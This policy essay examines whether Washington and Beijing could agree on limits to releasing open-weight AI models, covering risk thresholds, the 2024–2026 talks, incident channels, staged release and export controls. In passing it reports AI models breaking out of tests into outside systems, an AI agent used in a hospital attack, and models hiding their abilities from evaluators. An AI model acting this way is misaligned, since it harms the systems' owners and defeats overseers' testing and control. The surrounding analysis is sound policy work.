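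Chinese researchers have done more to turn red lines into something a developer can test. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute, and Concordia published a framework with red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. A model below the yellow line needs only routine monitoring, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to 18 American, Chinese and French models. None crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed it, and they needed more detailed analysis to decide. Two governments that distrust each other would find it harder than a well-funded laboratory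 to place a model on this scale.

In November 2026 Concordia and Z.ai adapted the framework to open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that evaluations of an open-weight model should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger, because the developer can't restrict access or monitor use after release. They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it belongs there. The Ditchley signatories might disagree, since they wanted the power to shut down every copy. Z.ai's participation matters because it publishes some of China's strongest models, and lower thresholds could delay its own releases.

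### From a red line to a release threshold

Suppose Washington and Beijing both accept the red line on weapons and want to use it to decide which weights developers may publish. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the estimated risk of harm, from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. Testers can measure capability more directly than risk, so the governments might agree on a test of whether a model helps people plan difficult laboratory work.

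In this invented example, testers recruit 200 biology students and give them a harmless task that needs some of the same skills as weapons work. Half may use the internet and any software available on an agreed date, and the other half may also use the new model. If 10% of the first group and 25% of the second succeed, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

The governments must first agree on what counts as crossing the line. Three existing wordings give different answers:

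- The Beijing red line forbids models that "substantially increase" the ability to design such weapons. A rise from 10% to 25% might or might not be substantial.
- In Seoul in May 2024, ministers wrote of models that could "meaningfully assist" people outside government in making chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A model that makes success two and a half times as likely probably does. The United States signed that statement, but China did not.
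- Meta set its critical threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, in a policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. This model would pass, since some students succeeded without it.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to withhold any model that raises students' success rate by 20 points or more, they could still disagree about this one. The trial's estimate is 15 points, but with only 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25. Washington could insist on withholding the model because the true figure might be above 20, while Beijing could point out that the best estimate is below it. Bringing the top of the interval down to 20 would take about 430 students in each group, if the success rates stayed the same, and a trial of that size might take longer than the developer is willing to wait.

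The limit of 20 is also hard to justify. If 50 people a year tried to make a weapon, and one in a hundred successful plans led to an attack, a model that added 20 points would cause one extra attack every ten years on average (50 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year). If only five people a year tried, it would cause one a century. Nobody knows how many people would try, so the two governments could accept the same test result and still want different limits.

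They must also allow for what people do to the model after its release. The testers would have to remove its trained refusals and fine-tune it as an attacker might. Suppose this raises the result from 15 to 19 points, and the governments add another 5 for better tools and techniques developed later. The total of 24 is over the limit, so the developer must withhold the weights. A closed model with the same abilities might still be acceptable, for the reasons Tse and colleagues give, but Beijing would notice that the stricter rule falls mainly on Chinese companies.

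Finally, the governments must choose the testers, but each may doubt that the other will test its own models honestly or keep shared test questions from developers. The test language matters too, because a model tested only in English may be more capable in Chinese. Dong, who is at Tsinghua, suggests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists from both countries can determine which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check a model without exposing its weights. But he accepts that politics will still affect where the red lines go and where the test data come from.

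### Have governments listened?

Chinese officials have heard from these scientists. The organisers write in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that senior officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the group presented the Beijing statement. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, as the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports. But an official can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything, and Concordia notes that the official accounts don't reveal which dangers were discussed. The day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, Premier Li Qiang called for global AI governance in a speech, but Concordia found his main messages very similar to those of the year before.

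IDAIS reports no comparable meeting in Washington. That may be the talks' biggest weakness as a route to an agreement, since the US government opposes international control more openly than the Chinese government does.

There is better evidence of influence on Chinese researchers and companies. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's approach to safety, describes early-warning thresholds in nearly the same words as the Venice statement, which two of the laboratory's scientists had signed three months earlier. The idea may have come from the laboratory, though, because its director had already proposed yellow and red lines that July. Z.ai's framework for open weights now has the same two kinds of line, and the company's chief executive and chief scientist signed IDAIS statements in 2024. None of this shows that any developer withheld a model because of the talks.

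Beijing may also have its own reasons for encouraging the experts. It supports the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of leading institutions that represents the country in international AI safety discussions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Beijing probably supported the group mainly to take part in global discussions, and that China's immediate priority was economic growth.

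Critics can fairly object that the same people keep agreeing with one another. Scientists met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss priorities for safety research. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members, 8 of whom had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Meta or Nvidia signed the first four statements, and these companies would bear much of the cost of a limit on open releases.

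Governments also have different priorities. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group in the consultations before the UN's 2026 AI dialogue to put help for countries with less AI first, while most other groups put safety first. Agreement among scientists is therefore a poor guide to what either government would sign, although the scientists can still be right about a model's abilities, and a test can be accurate without a representative panel.

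The objection that the red lines are too vague is stronger. People who would disagree about almost any particular model can still sign a statement that uses words like "substantially" and "unduly". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) acknowledges that even a workshop held to define red lines more precisely produced a list that did "not represent full consensus". Vague wording is normal in a first draft, and the scientists have become more specific since 2023. But they have not yet agreed on a score above which a developer should keep a model's weights private, and they could try to do so without waiting for either government.

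## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The two governments have agreed mainly to keep talking, to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. Proposals to limit what developers may publish have come from scientists.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and Biden left office without a second round of talks.

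Biden and Xi reached one agreement on AI. In Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise, because neither government had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and the United States had already made human control its policy in 2022. The agreement at least specifies which decision it covers, but neither government can check whether the other is complying, because from outside, a commander who weighs the evidence looks the same as one who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation.

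### Beijing and New York, 2026

During President Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic kind of strategic dialogue, while *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the US-based forum DigiChina, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

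By July the two governments were planning talks in September on the risks of frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the talks to cover intellectual property too, which would presumably include the dispute over distillation. It also reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

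Trump was similarly suspicious of warnings from American researchers and executives. In September he called fears that AI could threaten humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called such warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" to help the United States.

The first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency took place in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. The two chief trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led it as part of the eighth round of trade talks, CCTV News reported. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system at the talks for AI incidents that threaten national security.

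He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and report to leaders who can make decisions, so the trade talks are a practical place to start. But neither man is a specialist in testing models. AI is also now on the same agenda as tariffs and soybeans, so either government could hold up the AI talks to gain something on trade.

### The Washington summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

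| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese summary uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, but it suggests that the governments will struggle to agree on a definition of "incident", which they need and don't yet have. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the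 channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

A promise to exchange views requires a government only to attend the talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, but no major breakthroughs.

Officials on both sides soon made clear that their wider positions had not changed. Michael Kratsios of the White House science office repeated his opposition to global governance of AI, writing that dialogue must not "drift" towards it. On September 28 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing was moving towards America's preferred narrow focus on safety and alerts. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated that China preferred to work through the United Nations, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He added that China was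 willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue and other channels.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

In a speech on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of what the dialogue would cover. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), so testing may have been more an American hope than a shared agenda item.

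Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Existing naval guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically would break the first rule but probably not the second.

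The Shenzhen agreement covers more than the Lima one, but its limits are less clear. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of the trip. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, and neither agreement would affect a company that wants to publish a model's weights.

It is unclear whether the separate dialogue due in November took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by November 17. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without publicity. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

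Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expects them to leave tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce for that meeting, and mentions no AI agreement in preparation. The two leaders could still discuss AI there, although the United States has asked the G20 as a group not to govern it, according to Stan.

### Do the talks cover open weights?

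The agreed passages on AI don't mention open weights or a capability threshold above which a developer must withhold a model. Neither do the accounts of the talks from Bessent and the Chinese ministries. The exchange on testing comes closest to addressing open weights, because testers could apply the same methods to a model before its developer publishes the weights.

That exchange could be useful. In the release game, restraint can fail just because the two governments disagree about how much harm a model would do. If American and Chinese testers ran the same hacking tests on Kimi K3 and got similar scores, the governments would have less to disagree about. They would still have to decide what score was too high, and Bessent did not suggest that they would try.

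After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. He probably meant open-weight models, since attackers have been using cheap open ones. He thought the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and he didn't propose asking Beijing to hold any models back.

### What an incident channel could do about a published model

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so the Soviets would not think the United States was joining the war.

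A similar message could help after an accident with a closed model. Suppose an American developer's model escapes a test and breaks into a Chinese power company, much as two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Beijing might take this for an American attack. Washington could say whose model it was, that nobody had ordered the break-in, and that the developer had switched it off. Beijing might not believe all of this, but it could check whether the intrusion had stopped.

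Bessent described the channel as a way for a government to report serious incidents involving "its" models. If an unknown criminal modified a Kimi model, ran it on rented servers in Brazil and used it to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not regard the modified copy as one of its models, and it might know less about the attack than the hospital did. Moonshot couldn't switch the copy off. Speed is also a problem, because the AI agent in the Argentine healthcare attack needed no more than 90 minutes. A warning that took a day to pass through two governments would have come too late for the first victim.

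The channel could still help in several ways:

- Beijing could deny that the Chinese state was involved and offer evidence, which might stop Washington from retaliating.
- Moonshot's engineers could help defenders recognise the model's behaviour.
- Either government could pass on details of the attack so that other hospitals could fix the same flaw.
- If a thief stole unpublished weights, a quick warning might let repositories remove them before many people had made copies.

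Governments would sometimes hesitate to send these warnings, because a useful description of an unrepaired flaw also tells the other country's hackers where to look, and reporting a theft means admitting to poor security. A warning also achieves little if the other government won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to the US defense secretary.

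In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two governments still haven't agreed on when to send a warning or how to respond to one. According to EconoTimes' account of his article, one of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Open-weight models make incidents harder to interpret, because the first sign of trouble may be an attack by someone neither government can identify.

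In principle, a government could also use the channel before a release. Beijing could warn Washington that a Chinese company was about to publish a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which would give American companies time to make repairs. But neither government has promised to do this, and an ordinary release may not count as an incident. Abiri points out that notification works only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. His argument is about powerful systems in general, but it is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

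### A foundation or cheap talk?

The optimistic reading is that governments have to get used to dealing with each other on AI before they can agree on anything difficult. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, which Bessent said was the most ever in one year for leaders of the two countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder it.

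The 1963 hotline offers some support for this reading. Less than two months after agreeing to it, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their partial ban on nuclear tests. But the hotline may not have caused the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments and that fear could explain both agreements. By late 2026, no AI incident had frightened Washington and Beijing in the same way.

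On a sceptical reading, neither government has given up anything it wanted to keep. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. When Trump agreed to the channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, his administration tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The Geneva talks of 2024 also began with official support, but no second meeting followed.

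The sceptical reading fits the evidence better for open weights, because the two governments have not publicly agreed even to discuss limits on releases. It is less convincing for the incident channel, because using the channel could mean admitting fault to a rival. For example, if an American model damaged Chinese infrastructure, the US might report it before China had worked out the cause, to lower the risk of retaliation. The US would then be treating the channel as more than talk.

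## What could bring either government to accept limits on its releases?

By December 2026 neither government had proposed a limit on open weights that would bind both. Four developments might change that: a serious attack with an open model, a test result that both believe, a change in who leads, or better ways to check compliance. Releases could also be limited without an arbiter in several ways, some of which governments might find easier to accept.

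### A serious attack traced to an open model

A large attack would give both governments an example of the harm, which they now have to estimate from tests. Webster thinks attacks on Chinese targets are more likely than anything else to change Beijing's policy.

But governments may never learn which model the attackers used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to automate a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points out that Anthropic caught the campaign because the requests went through its interface. If the group had run downloaded weights on rented servers, no developer would have seen the requests, and investigators would have needed the host's records or the attackers' machines to identify the model. Closed models may therefore account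 for a larger share of known attacks than of all attacks.

An attack could also lead to accusations instead of limits. Six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's models. Khalid reports that the administration published no proof, and that Fable 5 had returned to the public only 15 days before K3 was announced, though it had also been available for three days in June. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that K3 "compressed a year's worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". Officials discussed blacklisting Chinese companies rather than mutual restraint. If criminals used a Kimi model against American hospitals, Washington would probably find it easier to punish Moonshot alone than to restrict Nvidia's releases too.

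A limit adopted after an attack would also come too late to stop the release of the model used in it. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without better tracking and testing, people may not discover that a model is dangerous until it has been released and misused.

### A test result that both sides believe

Anthropic's Mythos seems to have influenced both governments in 2026. In June, two months after testers saw a jump in its hacking ability, Trump ordered classified hacking tests of new models. In China, concern about Mythos strengthened efforts to protect domestic AI, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Officials there talked to developers about export limits and tougher penalties for technology theft. Neither response restricted open weights much, but both suggest that governments will act on evidence of what a model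 can do without waiting for an attack.

Open weights make it easier to produce test results that both sides believe. American and Chinese testers could each download Kimi K3 and Reflection's Beam, run the same tests and compare scores, without revealing any unpublished model. If their scores matched on several models, each would have more reason to believe the other's score for a new one.

Both governments would have to send the right people to any talks on limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries, the people who know most about testing often lack authority, while those with authority lack the skill to test frontier models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

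The two sides also use the term "AI safety" differently. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports, from firsthand experience of unofficial talks, that the Chinese side still focused on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filings and content rules. Chinese companies could make safety tests more familiar at home by publishing their own results. A column in Jewish World Review reports that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

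If both governments agreed that a model was powerful, each might also want to keep it for its own hackers. Khalid cites a report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working there. Such preparations would make Beijing less willing to stop building similar models. Military interest might still help limit open-weight releases, because a government that regards a model as a weapon has a good reason not to give it to its rival.

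### A change in who leads

In July 2026, China's progress seemed as though it might lead to restrictions. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported that policy analysts thought Chinese rules might soon change as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought both governments planned to limit open weights. Uren wrote that Washington wanted to protect investment in American models, a commercial reason rather than a safety one.

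By mid-October, the smaller gap had led to talk of limits but no actual limits. Washington had still not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer, as Zhou notes, and Beijing's draft offered automatic licences. An article in Tech Policy Press describes China as moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, but the draft doesn't go nearly that far. A Chinese lead might have a larger effect than the smaller gap did.

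Hedlin instead recommends that the United States catch up in open models. If both countries published frontier models, their promises to limit releases would be comparable. An American proposal that restricted only Chinese releases would look like an attempt to cripple Chinese companies. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet safety and performance standards, and suggests that closed developers sell others the right to distil their models.

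This could give Washington something to offer in a negotiation. But it would also put stronger American weights into circulation before any limit existed, and companies that had built businesses on them would probably lobby against a limit. Hedlin's safety conditions would help only if fine-tuning could not easily undo the safeguards, and developers have not yet solved that problem.

### Better means of checking

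Özcan and colleagues complain that nobody outside a company can verify whether it follows its own safety framework. One possible tool is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read it. A test could work like this:

1. The developer loads its encrypted weights, and a foreign tester loads encrypted questions.
2. The processor runs the test without showing either side the other's secrets.
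3. It produces a signed result and a digital fingerprint of the weights.
4. If the developer later publishes the model, anyone can check that the fingerprint matches.

This would reduce the risk that a tester steals the weights or learns about other projects, but like any check that reveals only a result, it could miss a model trained to hide its abilities.

Each side would also have to trust the processor. In December 2025 Washington let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but Beijing told customs officers not to admit them, according to Khalid. A government that refuses American chips for ordinary work is unlikely to rely on one for neutral verification, and Washington would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. The two might accept a simple device that engineers from both countries had taken apart, but that device would have to run very large models.

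Better ways to check compliance would help only if both governments already wanted a limit and each doubted that the other would keep to it. They would not give a government that preferred to keep releasing open-weight models a reason to stop.

### Parallel national controls

The Carnegie Endowment thinks that binding agreements with "real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but that the two countries could make progress separately, an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel". For open weights, this could mean that each government forbids its own developers to publish models above a similar level of danger, without either government signing a treaty or submitting to an arbiter.

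Washington would have to extend its review to open models and give itself the power to refuse a release. Tech Policy Press attributes the review's exemption for open weights partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and argues that the campaign went too far. A compulsory review would also need the First Amendment protections that Vagle recommends, such as quick access to a court.

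Beijing would have an easier task, because it could move the most dangerous models from automatic licensing to the prohibited list. It already reviews AI services before they reach the public. But *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* says that Chinese reviews are closely tied to controlling information, while American reviews are about security. The two countries could therefore have similar procedures and still block different models.

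Each government could catch the other's violations by downloading and testing the other's new models, but only after their release. A government could cheat less visibly by using an easy test, so both would have to publish their testing methods.

One government would probably have to limit its releases first. The release game suggests that withholding a model achieves little if the rival publishes an equal one, so a government can most safely restrict models with abilities that its rival's developers don't yet have. Washington could ban the publication of any model as good at hacking as Mythos at almost no commercial cost, since the leading American companies already keep such models closed. Beijing would give Washington little credit for a rule that cost American companies so little, but the rule would already be in place if Meta or Nvidia later built such a model.

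### Staged release

A developer can also put a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, after testing. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that the company announced the model on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. British and American testers released their assessment in between. A rule could lengthen this interval and require the developer to fix serious problems before publishing the weights.

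Access could widen in steps. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that a limited set of vetted users regained access to Mythos 5 first. The provider of an open model might give access to hospitals and software companies first, then to the public, and release the weights last. Before the weights were out, defenders would have time to repair flaws, and the provider could close an attacker's account.

The delay would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. A compulsory 90-day hosted stage would have left Kimi K3.1 Pro 154 days behind the closed frontier, instead of 64, when it became available to download. During those three months Moonshot would also have had to serve every user itself with scarce chips, and the American rule of November 2026 makes it harder to rent more abroad. Washington could offer licences for computing that a Chinese company used only during the hosted stage. But the Carnegie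 Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments, and these licences would be a small deal of that kind.

The main drawback for Washington would be having to tell Meta, Nvidia and Reflection to wait as well. Both governments could easily check the dates, and they could use a fingerprint of the model to tell whether the developer had swapped it after testing.

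Tests on a hosted model miss some dangers, because a tester who can only send questions can't fine-tune the model as an attacker would. The developer would have to give testers deeper access, which Moonshot might grant to Chinese testers but not to the American government. Somebody would also need the power to extend the three-month wait, because otherwise a model found to be dangerous would still become public when the wait ended.

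### Controls after publication

Governments can also regulate what people do with weights that are already public. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after publication, but only at chokepoints where users depend on something a government can regulate.

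The International Center for Law & Economics thinks policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to the points where AI systems connect to the outside world, such as cloud services, programming interfaces, identity systems and monitoring tools. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues for examining what models produce. If a model's answer contained a controlled weapon design, for example, sending it to a foreigner might require a licence.

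| Chokepoint | What a government could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Identify customers who rent a lot of computing, and report signs of an attack | Attackers with their own machines or a host in another country |
| Companies that host open models | Filter requests, keep records and close abusive accounts | People who run the weights privately |
| Chip suppliers | Get a licence for large shipments | Attacks that need only one copy of a model |
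| Model outputs | Get a licence before sending controlled information abroad | Users who have no intention of obeying the law |

A government can regulate chips both before and after a model is released. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* links chip controls to distillation, because a company needs computing power to train a model on a rival model's answers.

Washington would have to decide how far its authority over cloud services extends. Mayer Brown warned in June that if the Commerce Department can regulate remote access under existing law, its jurisdiction could reach a wide range of activity that export controls have never covered. Beijing would have to impose similar duties on Alibaba and other Chinese clouds. Khalid suggests that the two governments write shared rules on what AI providers must detect, log and report. Those rules could apply to any company that hosts an open model.

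Cheating on controls on renting computing would be hard to detect, because neither government can read the records of the other's cloud companies. Each could send undercover customers to see whether they could rent computing under a false name, or complain if attacks kept coming from the same provider. But these controls work equally well whether the weights came from China, the United States or France, and they cover models that are already public.

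Badly designed controls can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be raising the risk of them. Similarly, a rule on model outputs could stop an American tester from telling a foreign colleague what a dangerous model can do.

### A rule on what developers must do first

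Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before a release. This could lead to a joint rule that doesn't limit how capable a released model can be. For instance, the rule might require every developer to test a model with its safeguards removed, publish the results, warn both governments and wait 30 days before releasing it.

A rule requiring developers to test their models and publish the results would avoid the argument over how dangerous is too dangerous. Washington would have to make some testing compulsory, which Trump's June order disclaims. Beijing would have to add reports on hacking and biological dangers to the checks it already requires. Anyone could see if a report was missing, and other researchers could catch a false one by repeating the tests on the published weights, which they can't do with a closed model. However, a developer could comply with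 the rule, report that its model was dangerous and publish it anyway.

Abiri writes that the obstacle to limits in the United States is an idea that has already become policy. He probably means the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing oversight and winning the AI race. He argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that the winner's advantage disappears within months, while the loss of safety is permanent.

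This argument fits open weights well, since anyone can copy a published model immediately, but it is less convincing for the frontier as a whole. Rivals catch up with each American model, but usually after a better American one has appeared, so the United States has stayed ahead since 2023. American officials could reasonably think that lead is worth protecting, even if a 30-day wait would shorten it only slightly.

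### If a developer elsewhere publishes

Any limit on releases could fail if a company in a third country published an equally dangerous model. For now, few companies outside the United States and China could do so. According to Hedlin, one count found 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and only one each from France and Britain. Washington and Beijing might therefore need to persuade only a few other governments to adopt similar rules.

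A poorly explained limit could create more of these developers. After the American order against Anthropic, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to an article in Lawfare. Governments that fear losing access will pay for alternatives. They would have less reason to if the two powers promised other countries reliable hosted access to the models they withheld.

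A single release above the limit by a third party, such as a French developer, might end the arrangement if it had no escape clause. Such a clause could preserve the arrangement by letting each power's developers publish models up to the level of the third party's model, while keeping the limit on anything stronger.

The clause would also create a way to cheat. Beijing could let a Chinese company move some engineers to Singapore, publish a model there and claim the limit no longer applied. The rule would have to depend on who trained the model and who paid for it, as well as where the publisher was registered. Investigators could also compare the new weights with those of known Chinese models, though this would work only if the company had built the new model from one of them.

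Both powers could meanwhile share test results, tell software companies which flaws the model finds, and ask cloud companies to watch for misuse. They would want to prepare these measures even if they never agreed on a limit.

### The case against any limit

Companies and researchers have good reasons to oppose limits on releases. One is that users may switch to whoever keeps publishing. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the reversal on Fable 5 showed how hard it is to restrict a model while others offer similar abilities. Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, responded to the episode by telling customers to use open weights so they could "control their fate". This is a powerful argument against a limit that only one country adopts, but it is weaker if both adopt one, since most of the strongest open models come from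 the United States and China.

Limits could also weaken defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Early access for hospitals and software companies would help, but somebody would have to choose who qualifies. A small clinic or a volunteer who maintains free software might be left out, and criminals would look for these neglected targets.

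*Responsibility follows control* would let a government block a release only with extraordinary evidence, and only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. This standard is sensible if test results can count as extraordinary evidence. If only actual victims count, it has the same flaw as the demand for demonstrated harms in the July open letter from Nvidia and others.

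A limit could also protect a few large companies from competition, especially if both governments adopted it. A business that finds Claude too expensive can now switch to Kimi. If Washington and Beijing both capped open models while closed ones kept improving, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would face less pressure to lower their prices, and so would Alibaba with its closed models. These companies would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of open weights. The two governments could reduce this problem by limiting only specific abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, and letting developers publish models without them. But skill at finding software flaws is closely tied to skill at programming, so a developer might have to make its open model worse at programming to get it approved.
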